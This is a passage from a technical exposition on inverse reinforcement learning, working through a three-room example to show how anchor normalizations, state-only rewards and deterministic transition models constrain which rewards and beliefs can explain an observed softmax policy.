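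*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives a general test for such conventions. The model's assumptions divide the unknowns into classes of equivalent members, and a proper normalization picks one member from each class. If a quantity is the same for every member of a class, the normalization doesn't affect it. If it varies within the class, any unique answer comes from the normalization, not the model. In Gao's example, a warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius but only 3.6% in Kelvin. Here, the class consists of all rewards that fit the policy under T. The policy and the differences between Q values in the same state are the same for every reward in this class, but the difference between the rewards of R and L generally varies.

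In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2026), Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain point out that the policy is the same whichever action the analyst anchors and whatever reward they assign to it. They conclude that an arbitrary anchor is acceptable for someone who only wants some reward compatible with the policy. Someone who wants the person's actual reward needs the anchored reward to be correct. Rawat and Rust call the anchoring assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards even though the model fits the policy perfectly. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that without further restrictions, no data can refute the assumption that the anchored action has zero reward.

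### How economists came to use anchors

The first dynamic discrete choice models did not use a general anchor, because the reward had a specific functional form with a few parameters. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces this work to Wolpin (1984), Pakes (1986) and Rust (1987), who solved the decision problem and estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving the problem, by calculating differences in value directly from the choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust credit them with the calculation that starts from an anchor's reward and recovers all the other rewards, and list them with Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) among those who showed that the policy alone doesn't determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor.

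Magnac and Thesmar formalized the anchor argument as an identification result. Kang and colleagues restate it as a lemma that, given the discount factor, transition probabilities and policy, knowing the reward for one action in each state determines Q and r uniquely. They add that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch rediscovered this condition for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021.

According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed in 2014 that the convention of normalizing one component of the model to zero can seriously bias predictions of what happens when transition probabilities or discount factors change.

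### Rewards that average to zero

Instead of fixing one action's reward, van der Laan and colleagues choose weights μ(a|s) that sum to one in each state and require

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = 0 in every state.

If μ puts all its weight on one action, that action is an anchor with reward zero. Equal weights make the plain average of the rewards zero. The weights can also be the observed policy itself, in which case the person's expected reward is zero in every state and v consists entirely of future entropy bonuses. Averaging the inversion formula with the weights μ gives

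v(s) = −λ Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σₐ μ(a|s) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

This has exactly one solution for every T, for the same reason as before. The reward formula in the paper's main theorem has a misprint, omitting a factor γ that the paper's algorithm includes. In the three rooms, with L as the anchor and the true ring, the printed formula gives L a reward of −0.829 in room 0, where the normalization requires zero.

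To estimate the reward from a record, van der Laan and colleagues first fit a classifier that predicts the action from the state, which gives π. They then solve the equation for v by repeated regression on the states that followed each action. The number of rounds they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. Kang and colleagues keep the anchor and estimate Q by minimizing the sum of the negative log-likelihood of the observed actions and the squared error in the soft Bellman equation, counting this error only where the person takes the anchor action.

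Neither method requires the analyst to write down or estimate a transition model, which helps when there are very many states. But both still assume T = P, because they average over the next states in the record, which come from the actual transitions P. With exact data from the three rooms and L as the anchor, both would return the true-ring column of the table even if the person thought the buttons were swapped.

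### The smallest reward

Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the fitting reward with the smallest weighted mean square. Given weights ρ(s,a), they minimize

Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) [λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)]²

over v. The expression in brackets is the reward and is linear in v, so this is an ordinary least-squares regression with n coefficients. If every state-action pair has positive weight, the solution is unique for every T. If only one action has positive weight, the minimum is zero and the rule again reduces to an anchor with reward zero.

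The paper also gives a Bayesian interpretation, in which rewards are normally distributed around zero and the analyst has no prior opinion about v. The normal distribution is a substantive assumption about what people want, and someone with a few very strong preferences would violate it.

Belomestny and colleagues take the transition probabilities as known and prove a bound on how fast the estimate approaches the least-squares reward as the record grows. They also show that in general no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. But the least-squares reward may be far from the person's actual reward, so the estimate may be too, however long the record is.

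Explaining the same behaviour can take a smaller reward under a wrong T than under the true one, so the size of the smallest reward does not reliably identify T. In the three rooms, with equal weights on all six pairs, the smallest mean square is 0.386 for the true ring, 0.346 for swapped buttons and 0.408 if the buttons do nothing.

### The average reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for a policy that does well in a new environment, on average over all the rewards that fit. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so they can find this policy by planning with the average reward, which they call the centroid. The set of fitting rewards is unbounded, so they have to bound it before it has an average. They do this by bounding the value function and the soft advantage Q − v. They show that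 the more obvious choice, limiting each reward to between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before any behaviour is observed.

Under soft-optimal behaviour, every fitting reward has the same advantage, λ log π, so a loose enough bound on the advantage excludes none of them. The other bound confines each v(s) to the interval from −C to C. The reward is a linear function of v plus λ log π, so the centroid of the rewards within these bounds is the reward at the average v. By symmetry the average v is zero, so the centroid is λ log π, or log π after rescaling.

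So the centroid is the trivial estimator, which fits under every T. But this result depends on centring the bounds on zero in every state. If v(s) could range from 0 to 2C in one room and from −C to C in the others, the centroid would contain a shaping term and depend on T. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of the arrow actions and found that planning with the centroid mostly replayed the expert's demonstrated actions.

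### One estimate for every transition model

The next table gives r(s,R) − r(s,L), the reward for R relative to L, in rooms 0, 1 and 2 under each rule. "Average zero" weights the two buttons equally, and "least squares" weights all six pairs equally.

| Rule | True ring | Swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|
| r(s,L) = 0 | −1.522, 1.521, 0.001 | −0.422, 1.605, −1.184 |
| r(s,R) = 0 | −0.653, 1.739, −1.086 | −1.327, 1.534, −0.206 |
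| Average zero | −1.218, 1.826, −0.608 | −0.979, 1.758, −0.778 |
| Least squares | −1.087, 1.630, −0.543 | −0.874, 1.569, −0.695 |
| Centroid | −1.099, 1.792, −0.693 | −1.099, 1.792, −0.693 |

All ten entries reproduce the observed policy exactly under the transition model of their column. The rules disagree most about room 2. If the buttons do nothing, both lead to the same future, so every rule gives the log-odds shown in the centroid row.

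Suppose that the anchor is true, so that L really does pay nothing in any room. The analyst's estimate can still be wrong, because it depends on T. In general,

r(s,R) = log-odds of R against L + ½ (expected v after L − expected v after R).

The value of a room ranges from 2 log(4/3) ≈ 0.575, in room 0 if L does nothing there, to 2 log 7 ≈ 3.892, in room 1 if L does nothing there. If the person believes that L does nothing in rooms 0 and 1 and that R leads from room 0 to room 1, the reward for R in room 0 is −1.099 + ½(0.575 − 3.892) ≈ −2.757. If they instead believe that L leads from room 0 to room 1, that R leads from room 0 to room 2, and that L does nothing in rooms 1 and 2, the reward is −1.099 + ½(3.892 − 0.811) ≈ 0.442. So even with a true anchor, the policy doesn't show whether the person likes or dislikes R in room 0.

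It does show that they like R in room 1. Room 1 is the most valuable room under every T, because its value is at least log 7 ≈ 1.946 and the value of any other room is at most 0.405 plus half the highest value. If x is the expected value after L in room 1, the value of room 1 is log 7 + x/2, and the expected value after R can't be higher than that. The second term in the formula is therefore at least ½(x/2 − log 7). Since x is at least 0.575, this is at least −0.829, and the reward for R is at least 1.792 − 0.829 = 0.963.

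An anchor imposes n conditions, which remove the n degrees of freedom in v. This reduces the dimension of the set of pairs (r, T) that fit from n + nm(n − 1) to nm(n − 1), or from 15 to 12 in the three rooms, and all the remaining degrees of freedom are in T. The matrix I − γT(a₀) is invertible for every T, so every transition model produces an anchored reward, and all these rewards fit the policy equally well. A uniqueness theorem of this kind takes T as given, so obtaining a unique estimate is not evidence that T is right.

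## Requiring the reward to depend on the state alone

Every transition model can fit the policy because each action in each state has its own reward. Restricting the reward may therefore let an analyst rule out some transition models. According to Lazzati and Metelli, many researchers shrink the set of fitting rewards with such structural assumptions or with additional data. One structural assumption, which Ng and Russell made in 2000, is that the person cares only about which state they are in. The reward is then r(s), and actions matter only because of where they lead.

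Under strict optimality, the assumption rules nothing out, because a constant reward is a state-only reward. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no experiment can exclude a constant reward, even if the analyst watches the person in many environments. In the true ring, a constant is the only state-only reward for which a strict optimizer would use both buttons in every room. Under softmax choice, the reward has to explain the exact probabilities, which a state-only reward may be unable to do.

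### When a state-only reward exists

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition in their Theorem 5. By the inversion formula, every reward that rationalizes π under T has the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

If this reward doesn't depend on the action, it is the same for any action a as for some fixed reference action a₀. Setting the two expressions equal cancels v(s) and leaves

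λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σₛ′ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′).

Let T(a) be the n × n matrix of transition probabilities for action a, let ΔT(a) = T(a) − T(a₀), and let Δlog π(a) be the vector of log-odds of a against a₀, with one entry per state. The condition is then

λ Δlog π(a) = γ ΔT(a) v for every action a.

Conversely, if some v solves these equations, the inversion formula gives a reward that is the same for every action in a state and rationalizes the policy as usual. So a state-only reward that rationalizes the policy exists exactly when the equations have a solution. Under such a reward, the log-odds between two actions must come entirely from the difference in where the person expects them to lead.

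This gives a test that an analyst can apply to any T:

1. Compute the log-odds of every other action against a₀ in every state, and stack these n(m − 1) numbers into a vector b.
2. Stack the matrices ΔT(a) for the same actions into a matrix D with n(m − 1) rows and n columns.
3. Check whether Du = b has a solution u. It has one if attaching b to D as an extra column doesn't raise the rank.
4. If there is a solution, set v = λu/γ and compute r(s) from the inversion formula, using any action.

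The first three steps don't involve the temperature λ or the discount factor γ, so whether a transition model passes doesn't depend on the values the analyst assumes for them, as long as γ is positive. The reward in step 4 depends on both.

In the three rooms, with L as the reference action and the true ring as T, the equations are

−log 3 = u(1) − u(2), log 6 = u(2) − u(0), −log 2 = u(0) − u(1).

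The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the three log-odds must as well. They do, because log 6 = log 3 + log 2. (Every deterministic transition model imposes at least one condition of this kind.) Setting u(0) = 0 gives u = (0, log 2, log 6) and v = (0, log 4, log 36). The reward is

r = (−log 8, log(4/7), log 12) ≈ (−2.079, −0.560, 2.485),

which is the true-ring reward that we used earlier because it is the same for both buttons.

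If the buttons do nothing, D is zero and the equations require all log-odds to be zero, which is not true of the observed policy. More generally, two actions that have the same consequences in a state must be equally likely there. In each of the three rooms, the person presses one button more often than the other, so under a state-only reward they must believe that the two buttons have different effects in that room.

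Swapping the buttons reverses the sign of D. The equations still have a solution, with the sign of u reversed, and the reward becomes (log(3/2), log(3/14), −log 54) ≈ (0.405, −1.540, −3.989). So requiring the reward to depend on the state alone doesn't reveal whether the person knows the ring or has it backwards. The person likes room 2 best and room 0 least if they know the ring, and has the opposite ranking if they have it backwards. The same happens in any problem with two actions, since exchanging their consequences in every state only reverses the sign of D.

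### Policies that narrowly fail

Suppose the person pressed R half the time in room 1 and otherwise behaved as before. The log-odds would then sum to −log 6 ≈ −1.792, and no state-only reward would fit under the true ring. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest solving the equations by least squares, which in some sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. Here that spreads the discrepancy evenly, so the reward for R is about 0.597 lower than for L in every room. The analyst could read this as a mild dislike of pressing R.

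Sampling error makes an estimated policy fail the exact test even when all the assumptions are true. With the 1,000 presses in the first table, the standard error of the sum of the three log-odds is √(1/50 + 1/150 + 1/300 + 1/50 + 1/150 + 1/300), or about 0.245. A sum within about 0.5 of zero would be compatible with the true ring and a state-only reward, but a sum of −1.792 would not.

### When the reward is unique

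If a state-only reward exists for a given T, it may be unique up to an added constant. By Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues, this holds exactly when the constant vectors are the only vectors that every matrix ΔT(a) sends to zero.

The proof compares two solutions of the equations, v and v + κ. Subtracting one set from the other gives ΔT(a)κ = 0 for every a, so κ lies in the kernel of every ΔT(a). Replacing v with v + κ changes the reward by κ − γT(a₀)κ. If κ is a constant c, this change is (1 − γ)c in every state. If κ is not constant, the change isn't constant either, because I − γT(a₀) is invertible and so the only vector it sends to a constant vector k is the constant vector k/(1 − γ).

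The change κ − γT(a₀)κ is a potential shaping term, so the corollary concerns whether any non-constant potential gives a shaping term that depends on the state alone. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the underlying result to continuous states and actions over a finite horizon. There too, the reward can vary only by shaping, apart from changes that the person's own behaviour almost surely never encounters.

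In the true ring, ΔT(R)κ = 0 means that κ(1) = κ(2), κ(2) = κ(0) and κ(0) = κ(1), so the reward is unique up to a constant. In a ring of four rooms it is not, because the person alternates between even- and odd-numbered rooms whichever button they press. With γ = 0.5, for example, adding 1 to the reward in rooms 0 and 2 and subtracting 0.5 in rooms 1 and 3 leaves every choice unchanged, so we can't infer from the policy how much the person likes even rooms compared with odd ones.

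*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) described this problem in terms of linked states. Two states are linked if the person can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the four-room ring, rooms 0 and 2 are linked, as are rooms 1 and 3, but no link joins the two pairs. Fu and colleagues required all states to be linked. Cao and colleagues show that this is not always enough. If there is only one action, for example, behaviour gives no information about the reward, even if every state can lead to every other. They prove that linking all states is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states.

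*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that generalizing to new environments requires knowing a state-action reward up to a constant, and that knowing it up to potential shaping is not enough. Fu and colleagues also sought rewards that generalize to new environments. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learned policy, while training that policy to make them indistinguishable. The classifier gives each transition a score g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). When the two policies match, the ideal score is log π(a|s). With deterministic transitions and λ = 1, equating the two expressions gives the inversion formula, with g as the reward and h as the value function.

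*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* finds that AIRL recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, the transitions are deterministic, the data cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches its exact optimum. AIRL also takes next states from the environment, so it assumes T = P.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which only one state gave a reward. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and planning with it remained optimal after they changed the transitions. When they let the reward depend on the action, AIRL found a shaped reward, which did only slightly better than random behaviour under the new transitions. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run and then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared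 with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for one copied from the original demonstrations. The demonstrators in these experiments had learned in, or planned with, the real environment. The experiments therefore support the state-only assumption when T = P, but they didn't test demonstrators with false beliefs.

### How many transition models survive

For a fixed T, the vector u has n entries, but adding a constant to all of them does not change Du. State-only rewards can therefore explain at most an (n − 1)-dimensional set of log-odds, whereas a policy has n(m − 1) log-odds. This is 2 dimensions out of 3 in the three rooms, and 9 out of 30 with 10 states and 4 actions.

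We can also fix the policy and count the transition models that pass. Take any non-constant v. There is one equation for each state and each action other than a₀, and each equation restricts the transition probabilities of its own action. Together they remove n(m − 1) of T's nm(n − 1) dimensions. Since v is free to vary, apart from the added constant, n − 1 dimensions come back. So T generically has to meet

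n(m − 1) − (n − 1) = n(m − 2) + 1

conditions. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 21 conditions on 360 dimensions, which leaves 339. In the three rooms it is a single condition on 12 dimensions, which leaves 11.

A transition model T drawn at random from a continuous distribution would fail with probability one. If an analyst chooses one T in advance, such as the actual transitions, and it passes, this is evidence for that T combined with a state-only reward. The evidence is stronger when there are more conditions to pass. With two actions there is only one condition, however many states there are, so a single coincidence would let a wrong T pass.

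The free constant in the reward adds one dimension to the set of pairs (r, T), bringing the total to 12 in the three rooms. Assuming an anchor action also leaves 12 dimensions, even though it excludes no transition models, whereas the state-only assumption excludes nearly all of them.

Any policy can be explained by a state-only reward under some transition model T. For example, the person might think every action leads to one of two states, x or y. If y is valuable enough compared with x, small differences in the chance of reaching y can produce any log-odds between actions. A policy alone is therefore never evidence against state-only rewards, only against their combination with particular transition models.

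### Scrambling the next state

A large family of survivors has a simple form. Suppose that a state-only reward r and a transition model T rationalize the policy, with value function v. Let M be any invertible n × n matrix with nonnegative entries whose rows sum to one. Replace each T(a) by T(a)M. The person now believes that after every action there is a further move, whose probabilities M gives and which doesn't depend on the action. Under this belief, the same policy is soft-optimal for the reward

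r′ = r + M⁻¹v − v.

For the proof, let v′ = M⁻¹v. Then T(a)Mv′ = T(a)v, so the person expects the same future value from each action as before. The inversion formula with T(a)M and v′ therefore gives λ log π(a|s) + v′(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), which equals r(s) + v′(s) − v(s) and doesn't depend on the action. M has n(n − 1) free entries, so in the three rooms the family accounts for 6 of the 11 dimensions.

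As an example, let M move the person one room up after each press. In the true ring, R followed by this extra move takes them two rooms up, which is the same as one room down. L followed by the extra move leaves them where they started. So the person believes that R leads down and L does nothing. Since M moves every room up by one, v′ is v shifted by one room, v′ = (log 36, 0, log 4), and the reward is

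r′ = (−log 8 + log 36, log(4/7) − log 4, log 12 + log 4 − log 36) = (log(9/2), −log 7, log(4/3)).

In room 0, R leads to room 2, so Q(0,R) = log(9/2) + log 2 = log 9. L leads back to room 0, so Q(0,L) = log(9/2) + log 6 = log 27. The person therefore presses R with probability 9/36 = 1/4, as observed, and the value of the room is log 36. The same check works for the other two rooms.

The table lists this reward with five others. The row in which R does nothing comes from an M that moves the person two rooms up. In the next row, M leaves them where they are with probability 3/4 and otherwise puts them in a random room, possibly the same one.

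| What the person believes | r(0) | r(1) | r(2) | Favourite room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ring | −2.079 | −0.560 | 2.485 | 2 |
| Swapped buttons | 0.405 | −1.540 | −3.989 | 0 |
| R leads down, L does nothing | 1.504 | −1.946 | 0.288 | 0 |
| R does nothing, L leads up | −0.693 | 1.638 | −1.099 | 1 |
| True ring, then a random room 1/4 of the time | −2.632 | −0.650 | 3.127 | 2 |
| True ring, but half of all presses do nothing | −2.079 | 0.134 | 4.277 | 2 |

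All six rewards depend only on the room and reproduce the policy exactly, but each of the three rooms is the favourite in at least one row. So even with a state-only reward, the policy doesn't show which room the person likes best.

The swapped buttons and the last row lie outside the scrambling family. In the last row, the person thinks a press works only half the time. They therefore expect their choice of button to have half as much effect on where they end up, so v must be twice as large to produce the same log-odds. The reward for room 2 exceeds that for room 0 by 6.356 instead of 4.564. An analyst who overestimates the person's confidence in the buttons will underestimate how much they care about the rooms.

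### Other restrictions on the reward

A reward may also depend on the state and the next state, for example on going from room 1 to room 2. Write it as ρ(s,s′). The person's expected reward for an action is then Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) ρ(s,s′), and the inversion formula becomes

λ log π(a|s) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) w(s,s′), with w(s,s′) = ρ(s,s′) − v(s) + γv(s′).

Since ρ can be any function of s and s′, so can w, whatever v is. Each state gives m equations for the n numbers w(s,·). If the next-state distributions of the m actions are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for every policy, so the analyst can again explain any policy. In the true ring, a reward for moving from room 1 to room 2 has the same effect as a reward for pressing R in room 1.

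If the distributions are not linearly independent, a reward that depends on the state alone cannot explain some policies. Suppose a third button moves the person up or down with equal probability. Its distribution is the average of those of R and L, so the log-probability of pressing it must be the average of the log-probabilities of pressing R and L. This means the person must press it with a probability equal to the geometric mean of the other two.

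Amin and Singh define the reward as a function of the next state alone. Such a reward can explain the same policies as a state-only reward under the same T, because receiving ρ(s′) on arrival in s′ is worth as much as receiving ρ(s′)/γ one period later for being there.

We can also restrict rewards by fixing K features in advance, such as the temperature of a room or its distance from the exit, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The inversion formula then gives nm equations in K weights and n values of v, so T has to meet about n(m − 1) − K conditions. In this count, K is the number of effective parameters, which excludes constant features and any combination of features that amounts to potential shaping under T. State-only rewards have n features, one for each state, but one combination of these is constant, so K = n − 1 and we recover n(m − 2) + 1 conditions.

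| Reward class | Conditions on T | 3 states, 2 actions | 10 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any r(s,a) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State and next state, with m ≤ n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State plus a fixed cost for each action | (n − 1)(m − 2) | 0 | 18 |
| State alone | n(m − 2) + 1 | 1 | 21 |
| K fixed features | n(m − 1) − K | 3 − K | 30 − K |

These counts hold for generic transition models, and particular models can be exceptions. For example, the table shows no conditions for rewards that depend on state and next state, but such a reward can't explain unequal probabilities if the buttons do nothing.

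A smaller class of rewards excludes more transition models, but it may also exclude the right one. For example, assuming that only room 2 matters to the person (K = 1) excludes the true ring, because every state-only reward that fits under the true ring gives different amounts to rooms 0 and 1.

The analyst must also choose the features before looking at the policy. Otherwise the single feature log π(a|s) rationalizes the policy under every T. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* infers the features from the policy, but in a setting where the reward changes over time. There, requiring the rewards of all periods to share a small set of features still constrains them somewhat.

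### When the assumption is reasonable

A state-only reward is plausible when actions are just a way of reaching states and all take about the same effort. In one experiment by Fu and colleagues, an agent has to reach a target in a maze whose walls move after training. Of the methods they compared, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently found the target in the new maze. The others learned rewards that favoured the old route.

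In many economic decisions, the reward depends on the action as well as the state. In the bus-engine model that John Rust introduced in 1987, a manager decides when to replace an engine, and a state-only reward would leave out the price of the new one. If departing from a habitual policy ρ carries the relative-entropy penalty above, the reward gains λ log ρ(a|s), a term that also depends on the action. When the softmax model is read as having unobserved shocks, a button that is slightly painful to press on most days has a shock with a negative mean, which acts as a penalty on pressing it.

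Fu and colleagues also compared the two types of reward on imitation tasks in which the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on the action and 892 with a state-only reward. The demonstrator scored 1,811. AIRL may have done worse with the state-only reward because the usual reward for this task penalizes large actions. On another task, Swimmer, the two scores were almost equal, at 139 and 136.

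Ignoring how rewards depend on actions can lead the analyst to infer a false belief. Suppose the person who presses R with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3 knows the ring. Pressing L gives them rewards of −0.885, −0.501 and 0.693 in the three rooms, and pressing R gives 0.597 less in each because they dislike pressing it. These rewards produce exactly that policy. An analyst who insists on a state-only reward has to reject the true ring. They might instead conclude that the person believes both buttons in room 1 and R in room 0 do nothing, and that the other three presses work as in the ring. With these beliefs, the reward (−log 4, 0, log 3) ≈ (−1.386, 0, 1.099) fits perfectly.

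Adding a fixed penalty for R to the reward would avoid this error, but with two actions it also removes the only condition on T, as the table shows. Including the previous room and the last button pressed in the state can have the same effect. A reward of r(s,a)/γ received one period later, for being in a state that records s and a, is worth exactly as much as r(s,a) now. This later reward depends only on the enlarged state, so every transition model for the rooms fits again, provided the person expects to remember what they just did. The state-only assumption can therefore exclude transition models only if the analyst has a reason to leave past actions out of the state.

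## Requiring the transitions to be deterministic

An analyst can restrict the transition model instead of the reward by requiring it to be deterministic, which means that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Pressing a button, making a move in a board game or taking a step through a maze normally has the same result every time, so it is natural to assume that the demonstrator expects this. The demonstrator still chooses actions at random, but knows (or thinks they know) where each one leads.

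In the three rooms, each of the six combinations of room and button can lead to any of three rooms, so there are 3⁶ = 729 deterministic models. If the reward can depend on the state and the action, all 729 rationalize the policy, because the inversion formula works for every T. The single reward log π rationalizes the policy under all of them. Requiring determinism does shrink the set of fitting pairs (r, T) considerably, from a 15-dimensional set to 729 separate three-dimensional pieces, one for each model. But the observed policy gives no reason to prefer one piece to another. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10⁴⁰ deterministic models, and all of them fit.

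This changes if the reward must also depend on the state alone. Some policies then have no explanation at all.

### The cycle test

Let f(s,a) be the state to which action a leads from state s. With deterministic transitions, the condition for a state-only reward from Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues becomes

(λ/γ) log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = v(f(s,a)) − v(f(s,b))

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. Each log-odds, multiplied by λ/γ, has to equal the difference in value between two particular states. This turns the condition into a question about a graph, which an analyst can settle as follows:

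1. If two actions lead from a state to the same next state, check that the person takes them equally often there.
2. Draw a point for each state. Link two states x and y if some state has one action leading to x and another leading to y, and label the link with the difference v(x) − v(y) that the log-odds require.
3. Give one state the value 0 and follow the links outwards, adding the labelled differences to get the values of the other states. If the links don't reach every state, start again in each separate piece.
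4. Check every link that step 3 did not use. The model passes if all the labels agree with the values.

Step 4 amounts to checking that the differences sum to zero around every cycle of links. If v exists, they must, because the sum adds each state's value once and subtracts it once. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, step 3 gives the same values by every route. These values satisfy all the equations, and the inversion formula turns them into a state-only reward.

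In the true ring, room 0 links rooms 1 and 2, room 1 links rooms 2 and 0, and room 2 links rooms 0 and 1, so the links form a triangle. We found earlier that the three log-odds around the triangle sum to zero, so the true ring passes with v = (0, log 4, log 36).

Instead of checking every cycle, the analyst only has to check n(m − 2) + c conditions, where c is the number of separate pieces in the graph. This is because the policy has n(m − 1) independent log-odds, and v has only n − c independent differences to match them. Two actions with the same successor count as a cycle of length one. Since c is at least 1, every deterministic model with two or more actions imposes at least one condition.

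There are only finitely many deterministic models, and each is compatible only with a set of policies that has fewer dimensions than the set of all policies. A policy drawn from a continuous distribution is therefore incompatible with all of them with probability one. So observing a policy can be enough to rule out the combination of a state-only reward and deterministic transitions, although it can't rule out either assumption separately.

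### Twelve models out of 729

The log-odds in rooms 0, 1 and 2 are −log 3, log 6 and −log 2. None is zero, so in each room the buttons must lead to different places. This excludes 513 of the 729 models.

In 168 of the remaining 216 models, at least two rooms offer the same pair of destinations. If rooms 0 and 2 both offer a choice between rooms 1 and 2, for example, their log-odds measure the same difference in value, so they must be equal in size. The sizes log 2, log 3 and log 6 are all different, so these models fail too.

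In the last 48 models, the three links form a triangle, and going round it adds or subtracts each log-odds once. The only way to get zero from log 2, log 3 and log 6 is log 6 − log 3 − log 2, or the same with all signs reversed. There are six ways to assign the three links to the three rooms. For each of them, two of the eight ways to assign the buttons to the ends of the links pass. So 12 models survive:

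| R leads from 0, 1, 2 to | L leads from 0, 1, 2 to | r(0), r(1), r(2) | The same, if R and L change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | −2.079, −0.560, 2.485 | 0.405, −1.540, −3.989 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 2 | −2.079, 1.638, 0.288 | 0.405, −3.738, −1.792 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | −0.693, −1.946, 2.485 | −0.981, −0.154, −3.989 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 0 | −0.693, 1.638, −1.099 | −0.981, −3.738, −0.405 |
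| 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.504, −1.946, 0.288 | −3.178, −0.154, −1.792 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 1.504, −0.560, −1.099 | −3.178, −1.540, −0.405 |

The top row contains the true ring and the swapped buttons. Under each of the 12 models the reward is unique up to a constant, but each of the six rankings of the rooms appears twice in the table. An analyst who has excluded 717 models therefore still cannot rule out any ranking of the person's preferences over the rooms.

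The number of models that pass depends heavily on the policy. If the person pressed each button half the time in every room, all 729 models would pass with a constant reward. If instead the probability of R in room 0 rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the log-odds there become log(3/7), the sum round the ring becomes log(9/7) ≈ 0.251, and no model passes. The three log-odds of a policy of this kind define a point in three-dimensional space. The policy passes under some deterministic model exactly when one log-odds is zero, two are equal in size, or all three sum to zero for some choice of signs. These conditions define 13 planes, and the policy with 0.30 lies on none of them.

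A small departure from determinism is enough to explain the policy with 0.30. If the person believes in the true ring, except that pressing L in room 0 fails to move them about 14% of the time, a state-only reward fits the policy exactly. This reward is the same as the true-ring reward, except that its value in room 0 is −1.897 instead of −2.079.

### Relabelling the destinations

In the first two columns of the table, the rows differ only in the names of the destinations, so swapping the 1s and 2s turns the top row into the second.

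In general, if a deterministic model with transitions f(s,a) passes, then so does the model that leads from s to σ(f(s,a)), for any permutation σ of the states. The new model adds a deterministic move after each transition, so the earlier argument applies, and the new value of σ(x) is the old value of x.

A model is onto if every state is the destination of some action in some state. Applying two different permutations to the destinations of an onto model always gives two different models, because the permutations send at least one destination to different states. So an onto model that passes belongs to a family of n! models that all pass, including itself. With 10 states, the family has 3,628,800 models. If actions lead to only k of the n states, the family has n!/(n − k)! models.

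Relabelling changes where the person thinks they will end up, but the analyst still sees which state the person is in when they choose. The analyst can therefore infer from the observed policy how much the person values one action's destination relative to another's, and has to know which state each destination is.

### Swapping two buttons

The remaining six models in the table are mirror images, with R and L swapped. For the swapped ring, reversing the signs gives v′ = −v = (0, −log 4, −log 36) and the reward r′ ≈ (0.405, −1.540, −3.989) that we found earlier.

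In room 0, r′ = log(3/2), R leads to room 2, and L leads to room 1. To check this room, we multiply 3/2 by exp(v′/2) for each destination, which gives 3/2 × 1/6 = 1/4 for R and 3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 for L. These sum to 1, so the value of the room is log 1 = 0, and the person presses R with probability 1/4.

A person who has this reward and has the buttons backwards makes 45% of their presses in room 2, their least favorite room, because they keep pressing R in room 1, believing it takes them to room 0.

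In every problem with two actions and a state-only reward, whether or not the transitions are deterministic, the swap gives v′ = −v, and L then leads where R used to lead. If we write the old reward with the inversion formula for R and the new one with the formula for L, the terms in v cancel when we add them:

r(s) + r′(s) = λ log(π(R|s) π(L|s)).

The swap therefore always reverses the order of the values v. It also reverses the order of the rewards if the right-hand side is the same in every state, but in general that side depends on how strongly the person favours one button. The right-hand side is highest, at −λ log 4, when the person presses both buttons equally often. In the three rooms it is −1.674, −2.100 and −1.504. These numbers vary too little to preserve the order of any two rooms, so all six pairs in the table have exactly opposite rankings.

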